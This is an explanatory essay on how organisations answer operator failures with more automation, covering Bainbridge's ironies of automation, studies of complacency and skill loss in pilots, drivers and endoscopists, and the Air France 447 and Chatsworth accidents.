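# How organisations answer operator failures with more automation

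## The pattern and the terms needed to describe it

Machines do much of the routine work of flying airliners, running power stations and driving trains, while people watch them. An operator is the person responsible for running or watching such a system, such as a pilot, a control-room worker or a train driver. Much of the operator's value lies in intervention, which means correcting, stopping or taking over from the automatic system when something goes wrong. When an operator does not intervene, the organisation has to decide what to change, and it may give that part of the operator's job to a machine as well. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have warned since the early 1980s that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. If so, adding automation after one failure may help to cause another.

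The pattern has five steps:

1. An operator fails to intervene, or intervenes too late or wrongly.
2. The organisation blames the human link in the system.
3. It automates that link.
4. The operator keeps a smaller task, which comes up less often and is harder when it does.
5. The operator fails at the smaller task, and the organisation is back at step 2.

Step 3 does not have to follow step 2. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, citing David Woods, Richard Cook and others, describes an "old view" of accidents in which the system is basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to it. Even on that view, automation is only one possible remedy, along with selection, training, procedures and discipline. So the pattern includes a claim about which remedy organisations tend to choose.

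### The terms, with a delivery van

Suppose a delivery company runs vans on motorways at night. The driver sets a speed and the cruise control holds it, while the driver watches the road and brakes for slow traffic. Engineers call this supervisory control, meaning that a machine does the work while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. *Human factors in control* (Hollnagel, 2023), a set of lecture slides by a veteran safety researcher, reproduces a chart by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that sorts work by how predictable it is and how much of it a machine does. Clockwork is in the corner for work that is both predictable and automatic, and supervisory control is between the extremes. The vans belong there because a motorway at night is predictable enough to make automation tempting, but not so predictable that the company can do without a driver.

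The level of automation is how much of detecting, deciding and acting the machine does, from none to all. Hollnagel's slides list levels from direct manual control, through assisted and shared control, to management by delegation, management by exception (the machine runs and the person acts only when something goes wrong) and autonomous operation. The slides also contain a coarser scheme that is easier to use. It classifies automation only by who detects a problem and who acts on it, and gives a benefit and a drawback for each case. The van examples here illustrate that scheme.

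| Who detects | Who acts | In the van | Benefit and cost, according to Hollnagel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | No aids at all | The driver stays involved, but may become overloaded |
| Machine | Driver | A buzzer warns of slow traffic | Less monotony, but attention declines as the driver comes to depend on the buzzer |
| Driver | Machine | The driver touches the brake and the machine works out the pressure | Better correction of disturbances, but poorer comprehension |
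| Machine | Machine | The van brakes itself | Works well in the conditions the designers planned for, but understanding and skill fade |

Suppose a driver on cruise control fails to brake for a queue of traffic. The company blames the crash on inattention and buys vans that brake automatically. Drivers used to brake for queues often, which gave them a reason to watch the road. Now they only have to brake for what the new system misses, such as a trailer on its side across the lane. A driver might meet that once in ten years, after hours in which nothing happened, and have a few seconds to act.

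By then the driver may be out of the loop, meaning that they no longer follow what the van and the traffic are doing well enough to take over. They may also have developed automation complacency, the habit of checking an automatic system less because it is usually right. The two often go together, but a conscientious driver may still be out of the loop because the dashboard does not show which objects the van has detected.

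Automated integration is the linking of automatic functions so that they act on one another without a person in between. Suppose a van's camera reads speed signs and passes the limit straight to the cruise control. One night it picks up a sign meant for a slip road, and the van slows sharply in the fast lane. The van behind brakes automatically. Each function worked as designed, and neither driver chose to slow down. In *Cognitive systems*, a review of two books by Hollnagel and Woods, Bade (2008) quotes their warning that systems are coupled, that designers disregard the couplings at their peril, and that one system's failure can have consequences far beyond the immediate workplace.

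Integration also makes it easier for safeguards to fail together. If the sign reader, the lane-keeping and the automatic brake all depend on one camera, low sun in the lens can disable all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. The company may have foreseen such an emergency and created a prepared procedure, which is a set of written or programmed steps for a person or a machine to follow. The procedure helps to the extent that the emergency resembles the one its writers had in mind.

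### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the standard account of why step 4 happens. It deals mainly with process industries, such as chemical plants, and takes some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge starts from a view she attributes to system designers, that they should eliminate the operator because the operator is unreliable and inefficient. She finds two ironies in this view.

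One irony is that designers also make mistakes, and these can be a major source of operating problems. A designer who removes the operator still leaves human error in the system, because some of it is now in the design. Bainbridge acknowledged that there was little public evidence for this. People who had collected data on designer errors were reluctant to publish because the figures were hard to interpret, since some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and people disagree about where an error began. The same point has been made well beyond chemical plants. *ACME*, a USENIX presentation on computing systems, adds that design errors are harder to detect, tolerate and fix than operator errors.

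The other irony is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The five-step pattern depends on this part of the paper. Nobody selected these tasks because people do them well, so the operator can end up with an arbitrary collection. Because the designer was trying to do without the operator, the design may also offer little support for those tasks.

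Bainbridge divides the tasks that automation leaves to operators into watching the automatic system and taking over from it. Taking over is hard even for a careful operator, because something is probably wrong with the process by then and it needs unusual handling. The operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has removed the daily practice. Bainbridge's paradox is that automating the process gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling it could do.

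Bainbridge's discussion of monitoring comes close to describing the whole cycle. People are bad at watching for events that almost never happen, so designers add an automatic alarm. Bainbridge then asks who will notice when the alarm stops working. For rare events that an operator must catch quickly, she recommends artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". Her advice repeats step 3, but in response to a predicted weakness rather than an accident.

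The paper supports automation in some situations. Where a failure develops within seconds, Bainbridge held that a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she favoured doing it automatically. In other cases, she recommended keeping operators in practice with a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on operator training, so a company that automates and cuts its training budget in the same year is going against her advice.

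In *Ironies of Automation*, a retrospective that borrows Bainbridge's title, Strauch credits her with foreseeing problems that later caused incidents and accidents. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) add an assumption that she did not address explicitly, which they call the substitution principle. It is the belief that a new device has only its intended effects, so a machine can take over a person's function without changing anything else. They argue that substitution generally works only when the parts of a system do not interact and do not wear appreciably. The van company relied on this principle when it bought the self-braking vans and assumed that its drivers would be the same, with one fewer duty.

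Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on laboratory studies, industrial experience and an occasional anecdote. It describes the operator's position once the automation is in place, but contains much less about what an organisation does after an operator in that position fails. It therefore supports step 4 but does not settle step 5.

### Two statements of the cycle

William Langewiesche, a journalist and former pilot, wrote in *Vanity Fair* in 2014 about Air France 447, an airliner that stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disengaged. According to AVweb's *Debate Over Air France 447 Crash Continues Among Pilots*, he argued in the article that today's airline pilots lack traditional flying skills. In a later interview for 99% Invisible's *Children of the Magenta (Automation Paradox, pt. 1)*, he said the industry appeared to be "locked into a cycle in which automation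 begets the erosion of skills". He added that some pilots never acquire the skills in the first place, and that either way the result is more automation.

People often picture this pattern as a spiral between poor human performance and automation. The image is ambiguous, because writers on accidents also use it for what happens inside a single emergency. *Lessons from the Air France 447 Disaster* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) describes a normally safe system that can "rapidly spiral out of control" in an unusual situation. That kind of spiral takes minutes, while Langewiesche's cycle takes years and runs through purchasing decisions and training programmes.

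His version also differs from the five steps because it goes from weak skills to more automation without mentioning the organisation in between. Somebody there has to notice the weak skills, decide that they matter and order the equipment, and could decide differently. Langewiesche expects the cycle to end because he thinks aviation is heading for pilotless aircraft, with automation so reliable by then that people would only be in the way. If he is right, the cycle is a hazard of the transition, and how serious it is depends on how long the transition lasts.

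Hollnagel's slides distinguish two reasons organisations automate. In what he calls evolutionary design, new technology drives the process, and engineers make improvements whenever they can. In reactive design, the need to avoid past failures drives it, so designers remove the human causes of accidents by automating the manual functions in which they arose. He faults both approaches because designers pay little attention to how the change affects working conditions and treat each subsystem more or less in isolation.

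Reactive design covers steps 2 and 3. Hollnagel's diagram captioned "Ever growing system complexity" covers the return to the beginning. In rough outline, better technology and rising demands for performance lead organisations to build systems that do more. The tasks become more complex, while human capabilities stay about the same. Accidents follow, including what safety researchers call normal accidents, which arise from the ordinary workings of a complex system. Engineers compensate with automation, which makes the system more complex again. Hollnagel and Lind (1982), in *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems*, already thought that technology had produced systems too complex for traditional approaches to control.

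Factors other than operators' failures also drive the loop, which complicates its use as evidence. Cheaper computing and pressure to be faster would increase complexity even if operators never failed. Hollnagel also cites Lawrence Hirschhorn's law of stretched systems, according to which organisations use any improvement to work more intensely and at a faster pace. The van company, for example, might respond to automatic braking by tightening its delivery schedule. If crashes then continued, the schedule could be as much to blame as the drivers' loss of practice.

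### What counts as an instance

An episode fits the pattern only if an operator failed to intervene, the organisation's response to that failure is documented, and the response raised the level of automation. The document might be an accident report, a regulator's order or a company's explanation of a new product. Without this requirement it would be too easy to find the pattern everywhere, because nearly every automatic system followed some accident.

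Automation that an organisation buys only to save money does not fit the pattern, because no operator failure prompted the purchase. If the van company chooses self-braking vans to lower its insurance premium, the case does not count, even though the drivers may lose just as much practice and Bainbridge's argument applies to them in full. Hollnagel's evolutionary design is excluded for the same reason. Motives are often mixed, and such cases count if the documents tie the change to the failure. A case can count whether or not the operator had a fair chance to act, since an organisation can blame a driver who had half a second to respond and automate the task on that basis.

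In a single instance of the pattern, an organisation answers one operator failure with more automation. Escalation means repeated rises in the level of automation, each in response to a failure under the previous arrangement. It is harder to establish because a second failure has to occur under the arrangement that the first response created, and the organisation has to respond with more automation again. Lists of accidents are not enough to establish this. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, reviewed 37 accidents that involved the interaction of people and automation in aviation, other vehicles, process control and elsewhere. Such a review can show that the problem extends well beyond cockpits, but not how often the same automation prevented an accident, because it includes only accidents that happened.

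The cycle is therefore a hypothesis, and some parts of it could be true while others are false. Organisations may respond to operators' failures with training or extra staff more often than Hollnagel's account of reactive design suggests. Operators may cope with the smaller task left to them better than Bainbridge feared, or the new layer of automation may work so well that their weakness hardly ever matters. Langewiesche and Hollnagel are generalising as experienced observers, and neither counts how often the full cycle occurs.

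Completing the cycle also would not prove that the automation was a bad decision. 99% Invisible reports general agreement that automation has made air travel safer, and gives an accident rate of about 2.8 per million departures. The van company could go through the cycle four times and have fewer crashes each time, even as its drivers became less able to prevent the remaining ones.

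## Why operators cannot step in when they are needed

Experiments since Bainbridge's paper have tested parts of her argument. They suggest that an operator may fail to intervene because their attention has lapsed, a skill has faded, information is missing, or there is too little time. These problems often occur together. For example, an operator who has stopped watching also needs longer to work out what is happening, so a slow response alone does not show which problem caused it.

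### Lapsed attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on automation complacency. Forty people flew a simple simulator on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

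After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. The difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task, and both groups caught the failures efficiently.

So the participants could monitor the automation, and did it badly only when other work competed for their attention. Complacency therefore looks more like a reasonable way to divide effort than like laziness, though it goes wrong on the few occasions when the automation fails. High reliability is the usual explanation for why people stop checking a system, but the result suggests that predictability matters too, since some of the participants with constant reliability had an automated routine that was consistently poor.

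A half-hour session cannot show what happens over years of work, and an experimenter has to make failures far more common than they are in an airliner. Evidence from professionals helps with the first problem. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with the autopilot on, about 12% when they steered by hand with automatic guidance, and 7% when they steered by hand without it.

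Pilots whose thoughts wandered more tended to make more errors when navigating without the flight computer (a correlation of 0.56), but wandering thoughts did not predict how well pilots held their course, height and speed by hand. Casner and colleagues suggest that the pilots who made more errors had got out of the habit of following the flight's progress while the computer navigated. That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 people cannot rule out that weaker navigators happen to daydream more.

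Research on drivers is less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies of partly automated cars found that the automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some studies also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road.

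### Lost skill

The 747 experiment was mainly meant to find out how years of using automation had affected the pilots' flying. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a flight computer. They flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. The experimenters varied how much automation was available.

Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand-flying skills as somewhat rusty but largely intact. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (the display that shows which control movements to make) turned off. Even so, flying by hand made no significant difference to their performance on the arrival or the approach. They had more trouble with speed during the missed approach, a busy phase of flight.

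The pilots did much worse at navigation. The experimenters took away the flight computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, a skill none had practised since training. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

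The pilots still knew how to work the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Casner and colleagues compare this with a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots and then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills declined little, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position declined significantly. If this pattern is general, Langewiesche's complaint that airline pilots lack traditional flying skills is right mainly about the mental skills, and an airline that responds with more hand-flying practice could be training the skill that needs practice least.

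The experiment did not measure the same pilots before they had spent years with automation, so the decline is an inference from their training and errors. The test was also harsher than a normal flight in one respect, because the copilot was working with the experimenters and carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions. But all these pilots had learned to fly by hand thoroughly at the start of their careers, and Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying may not hold for pilots whose initial training emphasises it less.

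*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after.

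The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a small effect or a very large one. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years of experience.

The study has attracted several objections, and Budzyń and colleagues raise some of the most serious themselves:

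- The number of examinations nearly doubled between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the patients may have been different.
- The researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when a hurried examination would show up. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that this could affect detection significantly.
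- Zhou also finds it unclear how patients came to be in the unaided group once the AI had arrived. She thinks differences between the patients probably remain after the statistical adjustments.
- Not every measure declined. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods.

Another of the study's figures suggests the same thing. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, a higher rate than without it in those months but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had the system. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because their unaided doctors had already become worse. But something else about those three months, such as the heavier caseload, could also have lowered the figure by reducing detection in every examination.

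It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. When discussing other reasons detection might have changed over time, Budzyń and colleagues say that the skill of doctors this experienced is unlikely to change much over a few months. They think over-reliance on AI made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. The decline would then be mostly a lapse of attention that carries over into unaided work, which might be easier to reverse than lost skill.

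According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) found no such decline in unaided detection when they followed endoscopists at a single centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The longer follow-up is an advantage over the Polish study, but the research team included developers of the AI system.

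Even if the Polish result is real, it might not be a concern in every hospital. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise one part of a task less can turn their attention to other parts. They think this is unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills it will need if the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled work with the system switched off, similar to Bainbridge's advice about a period of hands-on control in each shift. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating. It provides suggestive evidence, considerably weaker than a randomised trial would.

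### Missing information

Even an attentive and skilled operator may lack the information needed to act. Casner and colleagues tested this in the 747 simulator by giving the pilots three faulty instruments and secretly disabling the system that normally warns of such faults, so the pilots had to notice and diagnose them unaided.

In the first two cases, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong, but correct ones were available elsewhere in the cockpit. In the third, the experimenters blocked the system that measures air pressure, so every airspeed display showed the same false value and checking another one could not help.

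| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 75% left their assigned altitude | 81% |
| Heading indicator off | 94% | 63% | 38% left their assigned heading | 56% |
| All airspeeds false | 100% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall | 94% |

Almost every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, so few failed to notice the problem. When the altimeter was faulty, five pilots did not check the other altimeters, and all five drifted off their altitude. When the airspeeds were false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the bad reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to keep producing enough lift.

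Fourteen pilots correctly responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the other half had between four and 13.

Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better on any of the faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures. The experiment had no comparison group with the warning system switched on, so it does not measure how much harm the missing warnings did. But it shows that very experienced pilots can know about a fault and still fly close to a stall because of it.

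### Too little time

Driving gives the clearest figures for how long it takes to step in, because an experimenter can ask a driver to take over and time the response. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, did this with 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers either monitored the automated car or read a newspaper until the car signalled them to take control. There was no emergency, and they could take as long as they liked.

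Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of a simulated driverless car, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 miles per hour, the speed in the simulation, the car would have travelled about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest. Drivers reading a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more.

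A designer who allows enough time for the average driver to take over leaves a large share of drivers without enough, and Stanton recommended designing for the full range. Eriksson gave the example of a seven-second warning, taken from some studies of urgent takeovers, which could be too short for an ordinary handover. Drivers who feel rushed may swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly, which might avoid a crash in an emergency but could cause one on an ordinary motorway.

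These figures don't measure how fast people can react in danger, because the drivers knew that nothing was urgent and had no reason to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton found that the drivers' times were substantially longer than those in the earlier literature. But the experiment also made taking over easier in one way, because the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds. The drivers expected to be needed again soon, unlike someone who has been sitting in an automated car for two hours. A driver with both hands on the wheel may still not know what the car behind is doing. Later researchers have measured the quality of takeovers as well as their speed, but they have used so many different measures that their results are difficult to combine.

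### Whether the problem grows with the level of automation

Suppose the van company from the earlier example is choosing between a buzzer that warns of slow traffic and a system that brakes by itself. The four causes suggest that drivers would cope worse with a failure of the braking system, because it leaves them less to do in normal driving. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two levels of automation.

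They divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counts as more automated if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. For each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated and compared that ranking with how well people performed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if performance improves with every increase in automation, −1 if it worsens with every increase, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

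Onnasch and colleagues found that when the automation worked, more of it was associated with better performance, with an average tau of 0.51 across 16 studies. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, more automation was associated with worse performance, with an average tau of −0.34 across nine studies. People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline as automation increased.

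When it failed, automation that gathers and analyses information did less harm than automation that also chooses what to do. In six studies that compared the two kinds, the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues think that people who choose their own actions keep a better understanding of the situation. They recommend that designers worried about breakdowns keep people involved in decisions and actions. If the company bought the buzzer, its drivers would still choose when to brake.

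This finding deserves less confidence than the −0.90 suggests. Of the six studies, apparently only two measured performance after a breakdown, with values of −0.82 and −1.00, and two authors of the meta-analysis had worked on both. The values also show only how consistently performance fell, not how far. Most of the 18 studies used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of studies reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ from simple systems in kind, not just in degree. The general trade-off is therefore better supported than the exact boundary, and neither has been established for a power station.

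### The four causes in Air France 447

The crash of Air France 447 shows how these causes can combine within minutes. The Airbus A330 was flying overnight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew, according to the *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447* by BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau. BEA's *Final Report* (2012) presents the accident as a sequence of events, each of which made the next more dangerous. It does not sort them under the four causes used here, and some events fit more than one.

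AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) reports that the captain had left the cockpit before the trouble began, with two copilots at the controls. At 2:10:05 UTC, about four hours after the scheduled departure, ice crystals obstructed the Pitot probes, the tubes on the outside of the aircraft that measure air pressure so that its computers can calculate airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed. The aircraft had several probes so that it could tolerate the loss of one, but the same ice affected more than one, a common-cause failure. The crew now lacked information, and closer attention in the previous hour would not have given them a reliable airspeed.

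The autopilot then disconnected, and the flight controls switched to what Airbus calls alternate law, in which the computers still help the pilot fly but no longer fully protect against a stall. Lack of time now added to the copilots' difficulty. They had to take control at once, at high altitude and with unreliable instruments, whereas a driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator could finish the paragraph before taking over.

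The copilot who was flying then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. BEA describes these as control inputs that destabilised the flight path. This looks like a failure of manual skill. Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, but they tested it during arrivals, approaches and missed approaches. Their results are weak evidence about handling an airliner at cruising altitude, where pilots had even less reason to practise. Surprise may also have contributed, and one accident is not enough to separate its effect from that of lost practice.

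The crew also failed to recognise that the procedure for loss of airspeed information applied to their situation. This was the kind of mental skill that had declined among the pilots in the 747 simulator, where all 16 noticed that something was wrong with their airspeed but 15 still flew to the stall warning. Those pilots had the advantage of being in an experiment, where they could expect something to go wrong.

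BEA's fourth event is that the crew were late to identify that the aircraft had deviated from its flight path. The obvious cause is a failure of attention, since the climb was visible on instruments that did not depend on airspeed. This failure differed from complacency, because the sequence started with ice in the probes and not with a crew who had stopped watching. The two copilots had too little attention to fly the aircraft and work out what was wrong with it at the same time.

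The aircraft stalled within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting. It hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the disconnection, and everyone on board died. Four minutes is about ten times as long as the slowest driver needed to take over in the Southampton simulator. But the aircraft was easiest to save in the first minute, when holding a steady pitch and thrust would probably have been enough, and that was when the copilots understood least about what was happening.

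## How an operator's failure becomes an order for automation

After an accident, investigators explain what happened, and managers, regulators or legislators decide what to change. Railways are a useful example of this decision because they have long used machines that check, override or replace the driver.

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal near Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train head-on. Twenty-five people died, including the commuter train's driver, and 102 injured passengers went to hospital. Less than five weeks later, the United States enacted a law requiring railways to install equipment that brakes a train if the driver fails to.

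### The missed signal

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the engineer's last few minutes from signal logs, the train's data recorder and his phone records. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 With Union Pacific Train LOF65-12* (2010).

- At 4:17:45 p.m. the train passed a flashing yellow signal, which meant that the engineer should be ready to stop at the second signal ahead. He announced it over the radio, as the rules required.
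- At 4:18:41 it passed a solid yellow signal, which meant that he should be ready to stop at the next one. No recording has him announcing it.
- After 57 seconds at Chatsworth station, he accelerated to 54 mph. The rules limited him to 40 mph until he could see that the next signal was clear.
- At 4:21:03 he received a text message.
- At 4:21:56 the train passed the red signal at 44 mph. Five seconds later, the phone network logged his reply to the message.
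- At 4:22:23 the trains collided, each travelling at just over 40 mph.

The engineer was active throughout, ringing the bell, sounding the horn for road crossings and adjusting the throttle and brakes. The NTSB described these as ingrained tasks that he could do with little conscious effort. He was driving by hand, so automation had not caused his lapse in attention, and Chatsworth can therefore show only how the cycle begins.

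### Where the search for causes stops

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the engineer's failure to notice and obey the red signal because he was texting. He was the last person who could have prevented the collision. Woods and Cook write in *Perspectives on Human Error* that the search for causes tends to end at the person or group closest to the accident who could have acted differently.

An early example is from 1796, when the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant Kinnebrook because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later found that observers in general differed widely, because the method made them combine what they saw through a telescope with what they heard from a clock. A new assistant would have had the same difficulty. In 1947, when investigators were blaming military aircraft crashes on pilot error, the psychologists Fitts and Jones found that pilots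 often misread instruments or operated the wrong control because of the cockpit's layout. In both cases, redesigning the tools helped.

In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) give several reasons why operators are blamed so often. An operator is nearly always present when a system fails, and is formally responsible for running it safely. Tracing causes further back is hard because it requires knowing how the situation looked to the operator. Operators also prevent so many failures that the system comes to seem safe by design, which makes the remaining failures look like the operators' fault.

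Woods and colleagues say that investigators typically attribute about 75% of critical incidents in large complex systems to human error. They say the belief behind such figures has led many designers to use technology to remove the operator or limit what the operator can do. The 75% figure is weak support for that policy. If investigators tend to stop looking for causes when they reach the person closest to the incident, the figure partly measures where they stopped. It also leaves out every time an operator prevented an accident.

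The Chatsworth investigators looked beyond the engineer. The train's conductor and three people on the station platform said that the signal had been green when the train left. Investigators checked the signal and its logs, which showed that it had been red. They then had observers look at the signal from the same platform, about a mile away. The observers could identify a green or flashing yellow light but could not reliably identify a red one. The NTSB concluded that the witnesses may have seen the colour they expected. The engineer had the same poor view from the station, but he had already passed two yellow signals, and the red light became easier to see as he approached. In this case, the last person in the chain had good information and a simple way to prevent the accident.

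### How knowing the outcome changes the judgement

Investigators know how events turned out, and experiments suggest that this affects how they judge the people involved. In a typical experiment on outcome bias, researchers give two groups the same description of someone's decision, but tell one group that it ended badly and the other that the result was neutral. Woods and Cook report that people who hear about the bad result judge the decision more severely.

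Professionals also judge decisions by their outcomes. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked anaesthetists to rate the care in pairs of cases that differed only in outcome. The anaesthetists consistently rated the care as substandard when the outcome was bad and as acceptable when it was neutral. Inferring a bad decision from a bad outcome can be reasonable when little else is known, but these reviewers had the details of the care.

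Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once it is known. Fischhoff (1975) described historical and social events to participants and told some of them how the events had ended. He then asked everyone how likely each of several endings had been. Those who had been told an ending were supposed to ignore it, but they still rated it as more likely than the other participants did. In further experiments, people overestimated what others had known beforehand and misremembered what they themselves had known.

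Participants in these experiments judged short descriptions, whereas accident investigators may spend a year on the evidence. More evidence might correct the bias, but it might also make the outcome look inevitable. Woods and colleagues cite an experiment by Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie (1991), in which people showed more hindsight bias when they had a causal explanation for the outcome, which is what investigators are employed to find, than when it was due to chance. Warning people about the bias does not seem to help, but asking them to explain how other outcomes could have happened works better.

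Hindsight may also make a task look easier to automate, because an action that seems obvious also seems simple enough to turn into a rule for a machine. At Chatsworth the task was largely that simple, since the rule was to stop at a red signal and the signalling equipment already registered that the signal was red. A rule for Air France 447 would be much harder to write, because it would have to cover an aircraft whose own speed measurements were wrong.

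### The remedies on offer

Woods and Cook list what organisations usually do after deciding that human error was the cause: remove the person involved, retrain others, urge everyone to try harder, and regiment the work through policies, procedures and automation. An organisation can also add staff or redesign the equipment. The table applies these remedies to the case of a driver who passes a red signal while texting.

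| Remedy | What it could mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | Dismiss drivers who use phones | Deters only drivers who expect managers to find out |
| Training | Repeat the lessons on signals and phones | Does little for a driver who already knows the rules |
| Procedures | Require radio calls or lower speeds | Depend on the person who has stopped paying attention |
| Staffing | Put a second person in the cab | Adds a wage to every trip, and two people can distract each other |
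| Redesign | Make signals easier to see | The driver still has to look |
| Automation | Brake the train before it passes a red signal | Costs a lot, takes years and can fail in new ways |

The NTSB ruled out the crew's training and experience as a cause of the Chatsworth collision, so more training on signals would have made little sense. Metrolink also had plenty of procedures already. Engineers had to announce every signal, conductors had to repeat back any signal that was not clear, and trains leaving a station had to stay below 40 mph until the next signal was visibly clear. All three failed within about four minutes. The engineer announced one yellow signal but apparently not the next, the conductor did not repeat back the one the engineer announced, and the train went too fast.

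An earlier accident on the same commuter network illustrates the problem with staffing. In 2002, a freight train hit a standing Metrolink train at Placentia, killing two people (NTSB, *Collision of Burlington Northern Santa Fe Freight Train with Metrolink Passenger Train*, 2003). The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that the freight train's two crew members had been engrossed in conversation and missed a yellow signal. One accident does not show that a second crew member is useless, because nobody records how often one crew member alerts another to a signal in time.

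Metrolink emphasised discipline and surveillance. Its *NTSB Concludes "Egregious" Behavior of Connex Engineer is Cause of Chatsworth Collision* (2010) presented the NTSB's recommendations as support for the cameras Metrolink had installed facing into the cab. A camera makes it easier to catch a driver with a phone, but it does not raise the level of automation, because a person still does all the driving. The headline also identified the engineer by his employer, the contractor Connex, and a railway has obvious reasons to prefer an account that attributes an accident to another company's employee.

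### What favours automation

One influence is the hierarchy of controls, a safety doctrine commonly taught to safety professionals. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous, and then by engineered controls, such as a guard on a saw. Training and procedures rank below engineered controls because a guard works whether or not anyone remembers the training. Protective equipment comes last.

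An automatic brake deserves the same high rank as a machine guard if it works without supervision. But if someone has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, the remedy still depends on the kind of attention that Bainbridge thought especially hard to maintain. An organisation that ranks all automation as an engineered control therefore overestimates some of it.

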